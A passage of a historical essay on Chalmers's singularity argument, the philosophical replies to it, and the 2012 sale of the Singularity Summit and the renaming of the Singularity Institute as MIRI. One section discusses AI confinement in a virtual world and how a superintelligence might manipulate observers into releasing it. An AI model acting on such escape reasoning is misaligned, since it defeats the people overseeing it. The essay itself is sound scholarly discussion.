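The amplification premise is Good's feedback loop, and it depends on an assumption that Good did not spell out. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself.

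A small change in this assumption makes a very large difference. The table starts from an ability of 1 and compares steady gains of 10% with gains that halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%), Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns. In the last column, the gains shrink more slowly, with the tenth gain a tenth of the first and the fiftieth a fiftieth.

| Generation | Steady 10% gains | Gains that halve | Gains that shrink more slowly |
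|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

With steady gains, the fiftieth machine is about 117 times as able as the starting point. With halving gains, the total gain never passes about 21%, however many generations there are. In the last column, ability has no upper limit, but reaching 100 times the starting level would take about 60 billion billion generations. A sceptic therefore only needs to show that each improvement is somewhat harder to make than the one before, not that intelligence has a ceiling.

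Chalmers knew that this was the weakest point in his argument. He defended it by arguing that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design, as with Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who would have designed nothing important. The example shows that one large step was possible in the 1930s and 1940s. But the thesis requires repeated steps of the same proportional size, each starting from the previous machine. At 10% a generation, reaching 100 times human ability takes 49 steps.

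He also had a fallback argument, which he called a speed explosion. If machines took two years to design hardware twice as fast, and then ran on it, the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. An infinite series of doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process long before speeds became infinite, but a machine with only human intelligence would still change the world if it thought a million times faster.

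Chalmers argued that the case for an intelligence explosion does not require intelligence to be a single quantity, which some people deny it is. The argument works with any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. If programming ability explodes, other abilities will grow to the extent that they depend on it. He expected this to hold better for science than for wisdom or happiness, so an explosion might greatly improve research without making the world wiser.

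### Values, virtual worlds and uploads

In the middle of the article, Chalmers discussed how to make an intelligence explosion turn out well and referred readers to the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* for a fuller treatment. He wrote that if an AI valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

Chalmers's contribution was to connect this problem with an old dispute. David Hume held that reason serves desires and does not choose them, so a being of any intelligence could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right, and intelligence brings rationality, then an intelligence explosion would also be a "morality explosion". Yudkowsky had assumed something similar in 2000 but later abandoned the idea. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain, and he advised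 designers to build in good values instead of waiting for them to appear. He thought Yudkowsky's hope of proving that a machine would stay friendly was a good ideal to aim for, but that the first AI was unlikely to meet it.

Chalmers also wanted designers to test early systems in a virtual world with no direct connection to ours. He called the perfect version a "leakproof singularity" and showed that it could not exist. The virtual world is useful only if people observe it, and what they see affects them. A superintelligence that could talk to them might promise to cure diseases, or work out from human psychology which message would persuade them to let it out. Even one that could not talk might manage this if it had access to human writing, so designers would also have to keep out information about people. Chalmers still recommended the method for the early stages, when the machines would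 be less capable. Developers in the 2020s did nearly the reverse, training their models on enormous amounts of human writing and then connecting many of them to the internet.

He worried about the machines' interests too. If the simulated beings were conscious, switching off their world would be "a form of genocide", so he suggested slowing the simulation down while people decided what to do.

In the last part, Chalmers asked whether people could join the machines by uploading. He split this into a question about consciousness and a question about identity. For consciousness, he imagined surgeons replacing a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour never changes, and she still says she is conscious. If her experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded, she would at some point have lost half of her experience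 while sincerely insisting that nothing was wrong. He found both outcomes much harder to believe than her staying conscious throughout. He concluded that consciousness depends on how a system is organized, not on what it is made of.

It was harder to say whether an uploaded person would be the same person as the original. Suppose a machine scans Dave's brain without damaging it and creates a digital copy. The biological Dave is still there, so most people would say that he is Dave and the copy is somebody else. It is hard to see why destroying the original should turn the copy into Dave. Now suppose that surgeons replace 1% of his brain each month for 100 months. Dave seems to survive every step, so he should survive the whole process, and if he can survive it over years, he should also be able to survive it over hours or seconds. The two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about destructive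 uploading. Chalmers leaned towards the view that Dave would survive, but said he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading himself, though he would be happy to upload gradually.

Chalmers's colleagues were just as divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38% believed or leaned towards believing that a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter, and 31% that the person would die. Chalmers also considered the idea of rebuilding a dead person from records, as Kurzweil planned to do with his father. He wrote that his own strategy was to publish on the singularity, which might encourage our successors to reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

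### The 2012 symposium

Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls discussing the talk with Chalmers at a party at the end of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where they agreed that it would suit a special issue. Awret, the guest editor, received enough commentaries to fill two issues. The contributors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, a physicist, a psychiatrist and Ray Kurzweil.

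By Chalmers's count, four of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly in favour of the idea, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. The remaining one, by Richard Brown, was about zombies, imaginary beings that behave like people but have no conscious experience. These numbers are a poor guide to opinion in universities, because the editor had invited many of the contributors and people who thought the subject silly had little reason to write. They are more useful for judging Chalmers's method. He had wanted opponents to say which premise they denied, but only three of the seven wholly sceptical commentaries dealt with his arguments in detail.

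One of the three, the Yale AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of improvements, each much smaller than the last, will approach a limit, as in the middle column of the table. Chalmers replied that his definitions ruled this out, because every generation had to beat its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. The reply is logically correct, but it only moves the question to whether machines can keep making improvements of that size, which McDermott doubted. Chalmers had better answers about how much room for improvement remained. He argued that evolution was unlikely to have stopped just short of the best possible mind, and that hundreds of AI+ systems working at enormous speed might achieve in a second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years. He thought a machine that capable would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

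Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers could not, even in principle, produce AI++, because they cannot create a machine of a mathematically more powerful kind. Chalmers answered that AI++ doesn't need a more powerful kind of machine. Mice, average people and Einstein may all belong to the same mathematical class, and nothing shows that Einstein was near the top of it.

The economist Robin Hanson, who had complained about the lack of opponents at the 2009 Summit, surprised Chalmers by calling his conclusion too weak to matter. Hanson thought humanity would reach superhuman intelligence anyway, because scores on intelligence tests had been rising for decades and culture kept developing. Chalmers pointed out that test scores rose by about three points a decade. At that rate, they would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but would fall far short of the gap between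 a person and a mouse.

Hanson's other proposal was more practical. He compared intelligent machines to a younger generation taking over from its parents, and suggested managing the change with laws and contracts. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer such machines, or that the machines would have reason to respect human courts. He cited what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. This was the stronger half of his reply, because a contract protects the weaker party only while somebody can enforce it.

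The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that if a singularity is likely, we are probably living in a simulation whose creators would destroy us before we reached one. He reasoned that superintelligent beings, if they ever exist, will probably run many simulations of worlds like ours, so simulated people will greatly outnumber real ones. Our creators would not want us to build a superintelligence that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that the creators would probably run millions of worlds at once and look only at the statistics afterwards, as researchers do with simulations they leave running overnight. Nobody inside an unwatched world could persuade an observer to let them out, so the creators would have no need to shut it down. He added that his conclusion stood in any case, because it already allowed for "defeaters", events that would prevent a singularity, and our destruction would be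 one. He could have said this about almost any predicted catastrophe, so his argument is little help in predicting what will actually happen.

Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who had spoken at the 2009 Summit, believed in the singularity but wondered whether anyone would see it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he imagined a society of minds running inside computers at ever greater speed. People outside could follow only until their brains could no longer take in what the insiders told them. Perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so the most advanced society might too. The insiders might notice nothing either if everything around them sped up equally. Chalmers agreed that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole process, but he expected an explosion to have effects outside, possibly including sudden death. He also thought insiders would find some slower process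 to compare themselves with. Hutter's picture resembles Vinge's limit on foresight, but Hutter based his on information theory.

One commentary, by Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Nick Bostrom, did change Chalmers's mind about the argument from evolution. They pointed out that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if that happens only once in a billion galaxies, so our existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. They thought animals such as octopuses, which evolved cleverness separately from us, could partly rescue the argument. Chalmers found the doubts serious enough to give evolution a secondary role and rest the equivalence premise mainly on copying the brain.

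Daniel Dennett, the best-known philosopher among the critics, hardly discussed the singularity. His commentary was called "The Mystery of David Chalmers". In its opening, reprinted in a blog post, *Chalmers' Singularity* (2012), he compared Chalmers's article to a detective story tighter than any of Agatha Christie's. The mystery was how Chalmers could think an upload would be conscious and also hold that consciousness is a further fact, beyond anything in a complete physical description of the brain. Dennett thought that Chalmers's own argument about replacing neurons undermined this view, and he suggested seven psychological reasons why Chalmers still held it. Chalmers replied that the argument shows only that if consciousness is mysterious in a brain, it is equally mysterious in a chip.

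Dennett's one specific objection to the singularity itself was that any human measure of intelligence would be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers answered that an explosion in the abilities people care about would matter enormously even if the measure was biased. Dennett also thought that society's dependence on the internet deserved more attention than the singularity, and McDermott said the same of environmental catastrophe and nuclear war. Chalmers replied that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

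Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the whole argument might depend on it. The best test of the thesis came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who remarked that what holds for designing machines may also hold for teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into a version of Good's argument, with a "superteacher" in place of the ultraintelligent machine. Teachers also train other teachers, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, because a teacher who is 10% better than a colleague does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and pupils' brains set a limit. Chalmers took the comparison seriously, though he thought a defender could argue that designing machines is different because a designer can change the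 hardware.

### A book that printed its critics

While the symposium was under way, Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart were preparing a larger collection, *Singularity Hypotheses: A Scientific and Philosophical Assessment* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012). Springer dated it 2012 but published the hardcover in April 2013. The editors said that many commentators rejected forecasts of a singularity as speculative and unfounded, and that they had therefore invited prominent scientists and philosophers to assess the forecasts.

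*The Singularity Hypothesis* follows several of its chapters with a short response by someone else, often a critic, a format that the Summits had lacked. The first chapter after the overview is "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute. Hanson, an economist, disputes their case in the comment that follows. William Rapaport responds to Itamar Arel's chapter on the threat from a reward-driven AI, and the philosopher Aaron Sloman responds to Jürgen Schmidhuber's on the convergence of history.

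The book also has a part on scepticism. Theodore Modis explains "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti put forward a "slowdown hypothesis", and Diane Proudfoot asks whether software immortality is science or faith. Bringsjord and two co-authors argue that belief in the singularity is fideistic, meaning it rests on faith instead of evidence. Journalists had compared the singularity to religion for years, and this scholarly book contained arguments for the comparison.

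The exchange sometimes produced agreement. McDermott had suggested that an intelligence explosion might run into limits on which problems computers can solve efficiently. Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that the limits were probably real but did not make an explosion less plausible. Muehlhauser reported that he sent this reply to McDermott, who accepted the point. McDermott's other objections remained, but no author or opponent at the Summits had been known to settle a point this way.

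### Searle, Floridi and Dennett

Other philosophers were more dismissive of the idea. John Searle had been arguing since 1980 that computers understand nothing. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, so well that people outside think he speaks the language. In October 2014, Searle applied this argument to superintelligence in "What Your Computer Can't Know", an article for the New York Review of Books. He argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives of their own, so there is no real danger that superintelligent ones might decide to kill us.

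Chalmers had answered Searle's objection four years earlier by defining intelligence through behaviour. A machine that produces the outputs of a superintelligence will transform the world whether or not it understands anything. A chess program beats its opponent without wanting to win in Searle's sense. Searle's argument matters much more for uploading, because a person who becomes a program that understands nothing has not survived.

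In a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, "Should We Be Afraid of AI?", Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford, dismissed both believers in the singularity and people who insist that no machine could ever think, describing them as two churches. He thought true artificial intelligence was logically possible but utterly implausible, and that nobody should plan for an event merely because it is possible. He argued that existing machines worked because people had adapted the surroundings to them, and that the real problems lay in how people used them. His warning against arguing from bare possibility was reasonable, but Chalmers's premises claim more than possibility, and Floridi's estimate of what was plausible was easier to defend in 2016 than after the general-purpose AI systems of the 2020s.

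Dennett came to a similar view of the danger. In *The Singularity – an Urban Legend?*, Dennett (2015) compared the idea to a rumour with a little scientific plausibility and a thrilling ending, and listed Chalmers with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among its "illustrious converts". He worried about machines with too little intelligence. Doctors would come to rely on diagnostic systems because the systems were more accurate, and a doctor who ignored one might face a malpractice suit. Each step would be sensible, but people would eventually hand authority to machines that understood nothing and lose the skills they needed to take it back. He may have been right about this but wrong about the singularity. A society that had stopped checking its machines would be in a worse position if those machines became more intelligent than people.

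### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In 2012, Chalmers had noted the lack of commentary on proportionality. David Thorstad, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, provided some in a 2022 working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In the abstract, he wrote that the hypothesis rests on "implausible" growth assumptions. When he published the article in *Philosophical Studies* (Thorstad 2024), he called the assumptions "undersupported" instead, a more careful word that puts the burden of proof on the hypothesis's supporters.

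He gave five reasons for doubt. First, a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence. Second, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have estimated, for example, that keeping chips improving at the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Third, one slow step can hold up a whole process, however fast the others are. Fourth, hardware is subject to physical limits. Fifth, large increases in computing power have often produced only modest increases in performance.

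These five reasons to expect diminishing returns count only against the amplification premise. A reader could accept all five and still expect machines somewhat more intelligent than any person. Thorstad argues that Chalmers's article and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which he treats as leading defences, do not overcome these objections. His case against Chalmers is good, because the article supports its most important assumption with little more than the example of Turing.

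The fullest reply is *Rebooting the Singularity*, in which Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. They also look for evidence about growth, which Chalmers had not done. Their model depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because AI researchers then improve themselves faster than the problems get harder, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

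This makes the proportionality thesis something people can estimate, though not yet very precisely. For software that solves one class of optimization problems, the paper cites a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42, which is consistent with both an explosion and a slowdown. The lower figure was corrected after a reader spotted a misplaced decimal point.

In an online discussion of the draft, the same reader objected that a thousand copies of an AI are worth less than a thousand researchers, because the copies share the same training and blind spots. One author replied with the example of copying a brilliant engineer called Ava, arguing that the copies would start out identical but could retrain and find new ideas, while a company hiring a thousand different engineers would soon run out of good candidates. The reader agreed that a few Avas would help, but thought a company made up only of Avas would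 be a "groupthink factory". Laboratories can test this by comparing teams of identical AI systems with mixed teams, whereas nobody could have tested Chalmers's premise in 2010.

Thorstad has not changed his position. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad, by then an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University, argued for working on present problems such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarian governments.

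### Did the singularity win academic standing?

Supporters of the Institute had high hopes for Chalmers's article. One thought it would help interested junior academics who lacked "social permission" to publish, and predicted that the study of Friendly AI would begin to enter the academic mainstream in 2011, but it took longer. The Journal of Consciousness Studies specializes in controversies that cross disciplines, so its two special issues were weak evidence that philosophers in general had accepted the singularity as a topic. Thorstad's article in Philosophical Studies, a leading general journal, is better evidence, although it argues against the idea. The journal's editors thought the hypothesis important enough to refute, and Chalmers's article was still one of the two defences that a critic had to answer fourteen years after he wrote it.

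Philosophers took up the questions more readily than the word "singularity". Chalmers's 2014 book chapter on uploading is an excerpt from the article, retitled *Mind Uploading*. His website now describes the original as "a long article on artificial superintelligence" with some discussion of AI safety. When he debated Dennett in Brooklyn in March 2019, the organizers called the event *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019). More than 1,200 people came, more than had attended most of the Summits. Imprint Academic did keep the old name when it reissued the symposium as a book in 2016. Philosophers worked on these subjects at institutes for global priorities or the future of humanity, and no well-known centre had "singularity" in its name.

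Four questions from Chalmers's article have become ordinary subjects in philosophy: how to give machines good values, whether people could contain a superintelligence, whether an AI could be conscious, and whether a person could survive as software. Philosophers can work on all four without accepting a predicted date for the singularity or a growth curve. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), sets out ways humanity might survive powerful AI: technical barriers stop its development, people ban it, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people detect and disable dangerous systems in time. Chalmers had discussed versions of all of these as structural obstacles, active prevention, good values and confinement. In December 2025 a philosophy journal printed replies by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to their critics, using the same format of target article, commentaries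 and response that Awret and Chalmers had planned at the party in Tucson.

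## How the Summit and the singularity name were sold in 2012

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit from the Singularity Institute, along with the name "Singularity Institute" and the web address singularity.org. The Institute got money for research and agreed to change its name. The Summit had prompted David Chalmers to write about the singularity, and philosophers were still replying to him in 2012 while the Institute negotiated the sale.

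### A year from offer to sale

Singularity University made the first approach in late 2011, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). The Singularity Institute had not been looking for a buyer. Its strategic plan that August listed continuing the Summit first among its ways of gaining people and money. But Michael Vassar, who had built up the Summit as president, resigned at about the time of the approach, and Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in November. The Institute did not decide to negotiate until mid-2012.

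Meanwhile, the Institute was improving the brand it would soon sell. Its old web address, singinst.org, was hard to remember. Joshua Fox recalls in *The Singularity Wars* that he kept mistakenly visiting siai.org, which belonged to the Self Insurance Association of Illinois. By July 2011 the Institute controlled singularity.org, and Timelines dates the move of its main website there to June 2012. Fox remarked that the Institute got the better address shortly before it stopped mattering. The new address probably made the package more attractive to a buyer, though there is no sign that the Institute acquired it for resale.

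The last Summit took place in October. In August a two-day ticket cost $635, over a quarter more than in 2009, and MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) said the price would soon rise again. Muehlhauser later called the event the Institute's most professional Summit. The two organizations announced the sale less than eight weeks after the Summit ended.

| Part of the deal | Terms announced in December 2012 | What followed |
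|---|---|---|
| The Singularity Summit | Singularity University takes over and expands it | No Summit in 2013 |
| The "Singularity Institute" brand | Singularity University owns it, and the Institute picks a new name | The Institute became MIRI in January 2013 |
| singularity.org | Singularity University acquires it | It led visitors to MIRI's new site until at least July 2013, and the buyer was running it by August |
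| Payment | Undisclosed; most of it for Friendly AI researchers | MIRI shifted its spending towards research |
| Co-production | The Institute helps to produce the Summit "in some succeeding years" | No new Summit scheduled by early 2014 |

Singularity University (2012) said in its press release that it would redesign the Summit around the subjects it taught, with AI and robotics as one track alongside others such as energy, biotechnology, medicine and nanotechnology. Supporters of the Institute had already complained for years that the Summit strayed from AI. Rob Nail, the university's chief executive, expected the conference to enrich the school's teaching and extend its network. Muehlhauser said in the same release that the new name would prevent future confusion between the two organizations.

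### The undisclosed price

Neither organization published the price, but the Institute's tax returns may indicate it. ProPublica's summaries of the returns list no income from asset sales in 2010 or 2011, then $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. The summaries do not identify the assets sold.

The first sum probably came mostly from Singularity University. The deal closed that December, and the Institute's investments had earned only $481 all year, so it can't have had much else to sell. The source of the second sum is less certain. Until 2014 MIRI used cash accounting, which records income when the money arrives, according to its return for that year on the website Civic Intelligence, so the second sum could be a later instalment from the same buyer. But by the end of 2013 MIRI held about $512,000 in securities, and some of that year's gain may have come from trading them.

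If both sums came from the sale, the total was about $698,000. The Institute's programmes, chiefly the Summit, had brought in $736,000 before costs from 2010 to 2012, but little of that was profit. If the Summit made, say, $50,000 a year after costs, the 2012 payment alone would equal more than six years of profit, and the Institute would no longer have to run a conference to earn it.

Muehlhauser credited Vassar with "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit", an exit being the sale that rewards a start-up's founders. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers, so it could not pay the Institute's daily bills. The Institute turned to its donors for those on the day of the announcement. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) offered to match gifts up to $115,000 by 5 January. The Institute later extended the deadline to 20 January, and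 had raised $93,000 by the time it sent its January newsletter.

### Why the Institute sold

The Institute could have kept the Summit, closed it or sold it. Jaan Tallinn, one of its main donors, had seen value in keeping it. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, he told Holden Karnofsky that the Summit was a place to discuss and spread the Institute's ideas. The Summit was also covering its costs by then. But the Institute had lost Vassar, and Amy Willey, the Summit's organizer, moved to Michigan late in 2012, so an eighth Summit would have needed someone to replace her.

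Fox had half expected the Institute to give up, change its name and close the conference, which would have freed its staff but earned nothing. The sale delighted him, and he exclaimed "Coase rules!", a reference to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if people can bargain easily over a right, it will end up with whoever values it most, regardless of who owned it first. The idea fits this case well because Singularity University was building a business on the word "singularity", while the same word had become a source of confusion for the Institute. Both sides could gain from a price between what the name was worth to the Institute and what it was worth to the school.

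The Institute gave its supporters a different reason. In the fundraising post, it said it had mostly been building a movement for 12 years and could now declare "Mission Accomplished", or at least accomplished well enough to turn to research. It had enough supporters that many qualified researchers were available to hire if donors would pay for them. A month earlier, Yudkowsky and three others had tried out this kind of work by spending a week in Berkeley on one mathematical problem in Friendly AI, partly to learn how large a research team should be. They estimated that their result was enough for one to three papers.

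The claim to have finished building the movement was somewhat optimistic. Later in the same post, the Institute promised to "try hard to recruit enough top-level math talent" to start a Friendly AI team, which suggests that it lacked mathematicians as well as money. The plan to cut back on outreach also depended on the sale. Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the Institute would have kept running the Summit if Singularity University had not bought it. If the talks had failed, the Institute would presumably have spent 2013 preparing another conference, whether or not it had enough supporters.

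### Karnofsky's critique

The Institute was also under pressure to show that it was well run. On 11 May 2012, shortly before the Institute agreed to negotiate, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why his charity evaluator, GiveWell, would not recommend it to donors. But two years earlier he had written for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame many people laughed off the discussion.

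His critique had two main parts. First, he thought the Institute's case for its own importance was wrong and poorly argued, and that its work might even make a catastrophe more likely. One of his objections was that the Institute had neglected "tool" AI, which works out answers and shows them to people, as a route planner does, but leaves any action to them. He thought this kind of AI might avoid many of the dangers the Institute described.

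Second, he doubted that the Institute had the right structure and people for the job. He warned that this part of the critique was risky because the group was so small that he could hardly assess it without seeming to get personal. The critique was so long that one LessWrong member proposed discussing each objection separately, starting with *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, on whether this was the kind of organization people wanted to bet on.

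Karnofsky also rejected a popular argument for giving to the Institute anyway. The argument was that if the Institute had even a one-in-a-million chance of saving seven billion people, supporting it would save 7,000 lives on average, more than almost any other charity could. Karnofsky pointed out that the Institute's own representatives did not rely on this argument. They told people to support the Institute only if its arguments were strong and it operated effectively, and he thought it met neither condition.

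Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, said the complaints were either correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the point about tool AI in the second group. Karnofsky counted the admission significantly in the Institute's favour. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser added that the Institute was going through "comprehensive changes". By September he and Yudkowsky had both posted full replies.

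Singularity University had approached the Institute about six months before Karnofsky's critique, so the critique can't have started the sale, though it may have made the offer more welcome. The Summit's famous speakers had not impressed Karnofsky, so another Summit was unlikely to win him over, but better management might. In January 2013 Muehlhauser listed the past year's improvements: a donor database, proper accounting practices, a regular newsletter, and a record of what each large project cost and was expected to achieve. Nobody on either side said that the critique had led to the sale, and the main evidence for a connection is the timing.

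MIRI's turn to research did not settle the argument either. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky by then helped to lead, recalled giving MIRI money in 2016 "despite strong reservations" about its research agenda. Open Philanthropy had not been convinced that MIRI's approach to AI safety was better than others, and had found the technical quality of the research hard to judge. It then gave MIRI a much larger grant.

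### The first year without a Summit

Muehlhauser's review of 2013 comes closest to testing the decision. He divided MIRI's outreach into direct outreach, which told people about the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and indirect outreach, which introduced them to ideas that might prepare them for that problem, such as applied rationality or effective altruism. Because MIRI no longer ran the Summit, it had little direct outreach left to measure.

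| Effort in 2013 | What MIRI counted |
|---|---|
| Talks at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook, two smaller technology companies and the Effective Altruism Summit | 15 to 50 people each, about 195 in all |
| A relaunch party and a book launch | About 65 and 75 people, mostly close friends of MIRI |
| New website, intelligence.org | 28,613 visitors a month, against 14,843 at singularity.org |
| Newsletter | 10,024 subscribers in December, up from 9,152 in January |
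| E-book, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* | 1,379 copies bought from April to November |
| Paperback of the first 17 chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fiction | More than 2,500 copies given away |

The talks together reached less than a quarter as many people as a typical late Summit, based on audience sizes Muehlhauser estimated from memory. He knew of donations that followed the talks at the Effective Altruism Summit, but saw no sign that the other talks had brought in anyone new. MIRI invited several major journalists to each of its two parties, and neither party led to a major story. He thought meeting strangers at other people's events was worth almost nothing, because they had to absorb too many unfamiliar ideas before MIRI's concern made sense to them.

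*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* did much better. Yudkowsky had been publishing the novel online in instalments since February 2010. It retells J. K. Rowling's story with a Harry who thinks like a scientist. The free paperback stopped in the middle of chapter 17, and an unusual number of people visited that chapter on the website, so Muehlhauser guessed that 100 to 400 readers a month were finishing the paperback and continuing online.

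He also traced how people came to help MIRI. Whenever he saw someone do something useful for the first time, such as donating or doing research, he usually asked how they had got involved, and followed the story back to their first contact with MIRI, its close friends or their work. The most common answer was now the novel, followed by the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to reason well.

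Muehlhauser's explanation was that each subject attracts a different audience. Yudkowsky's early writing was directly about AI and drew people interested in future technology. When he gave them basic arguments, such as that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, their answers resembled free association. The essays and the novel instead attracted people who wanted to improve their thinking and who were more likely to act when they later heard the case about AI.

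This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Muehlhauser didn't say how many people he asked or how many gave each answer. He questioned only people who had already helped, so he could learn how donors started but not what share of readers became donors. If 100,000 people read the novel and 20 donated, while 1,000 attended a Summit and five donated, Summit attendees would be 25 times as likely to donate. But a director who asked all 25 donors would hear about Harry Potter four times as often as about the Summit.

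Asking about first contact also leaves out what happened afterwards. Ethan Dickinson, a volunteer, discovered rationality through the novel and several years later transcribed videos of the 2012 Summit. One of the talks moved him to tears, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Muehlhauser's method would credit only the novel for his involvement. It also missed the Summit's most valuable effects, which came from a few unusual people such as Chalmers.

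The review compared the novel with small talks, not with a Summit, because none was held that year. The Summit had been covering its own costs, while MIRI paid Yudkowsky a salary as he wrote new chapters. Muehlhauser admitted that MIRI was still collecting data and that the results might overturn his conclusions, though he thought this unlikely.

Two other figures suggest that MIRI did not suffer from selling. Its website had nearly twice as many visitors under the new name as it had at singularity.org, although some may have come through the $40,000 a month of free advertising it got from Google. Donations rose from about $1.0 million in 2012 to $1.3 million in 2013. One supporter had said he would probably give more once the Summit was gone, and if others felt the same, their gifts would have more than replaced any that the conference used to attract. But a few rich people supplied much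 of MIRI's income, and any one of them could have changed the total by that much for other reasons.

The sale shifted MIRI's time from outreach toward research. Willey left with the Summit, and Michael Anissimov, who had handled the media, left in January 2013. MIRI cut outreach again in 2014, when it released 14 technical papers and reports and hired two full-time research fellows.

### What Singularity University did with the name

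In late 2012 Singularity University also bought Singularity Hub, a technology news website. Within a few months it had gained a conference, a publication and control of the best-known names in the field. It was becoming a company at the time, and the purchases removed most of the competition for the word "singularity", which it wanted to use as a brand. Fox had heard its graduates say "I was at Singularity last week", as others might say they had been at Harvard.

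MIRI still reached readers through its former rival's news site after the two organizations stopped sharing a name. In 2013 Louie Helm of MIRI reviewed James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* there. The book is about the dangers of AI and describes MIRI's work in some detail. Helm's review led to at least 60 sales. Muehlhauser's review, on Kurzweil's website, had about 8,500 views in its first month and led to at least 20 sales.

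Singularity University held no Summit in 2013, and in early 2014 Muehlhauser was still waiting for it to schedule one. He expected MIRI to help produce the event for the next couple of years with very little effort. According to Timelines, though, Singularity University did not continue the Summit's original tradition. EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, took on some of the Summit's features. Willey, by then Amy Willey Labenz, organized EA Global in some years.

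The new owner later used the name much like a franchise, and by 2025 local partners had held conferences under it on four continents.

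## Why AI risk organizations stopped using the word

The Singularity Institute kept its name for nearly eight weeks after the sale, then became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. The contract required the organization to change its name, but it didn't bar anyone from talking about the singularity. Even so, most of the people who worried about AI stopped talking about it over the next few years, including some who had nothing to do with the sale.

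### How the Institute became MIRI

Staff had been considering a new name since at least June 2012, six months before they announced the sale. One of them asked LessWrong readers for ideas in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012). The post began with a possible supporter who had found the Institute's website and sent its short summary to an AI researcher, asking whether the group was serious. The researcher replied by criticizing Kurzweil's technology curves, which the summary did not mention. The staff member suspected that the researcher had seen the word "singularity" and read no further.

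The post suggested four names: the Center for AI Safety, the I. J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. It also said that the Institute would almost certainly not change its name within a year, but the Institute changed it about seven months later. Other organizations later used two of the suggested names, one in shortened form. AI Impacts studies AI forecasts, and the Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit founded in 2022.

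"Center for AI Safety" was the readers' favourite name, but one reader feared that any name about safety would make newcomers think of Hollywood films, and wanted something technical and prestigious. Another thought a centre for AI safety ought to work on self-driving cars. "Friendly", the Institute's own technical term, was even riskier, because people might think the group was "making androids to be friends with people". One reader suggested the acronym CRISIS, for "Catastrophic Risks in Self Improving Software". Another found it clever but too much like a film, and preferred a name that was "bland but respectable".

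The Institute's own market research supported the same conclusion. According to MIRI, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organization's work can change, so its name should be very general. MIRI gave the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study as examples of names that reveal little. It wanted a name that people could spell and pronounce and that suited its move towards technical research. It did not say how many people it had asked or which other names it had tested. Somebody else owned miri.org, so MIRI put its new website at intelligence.org.

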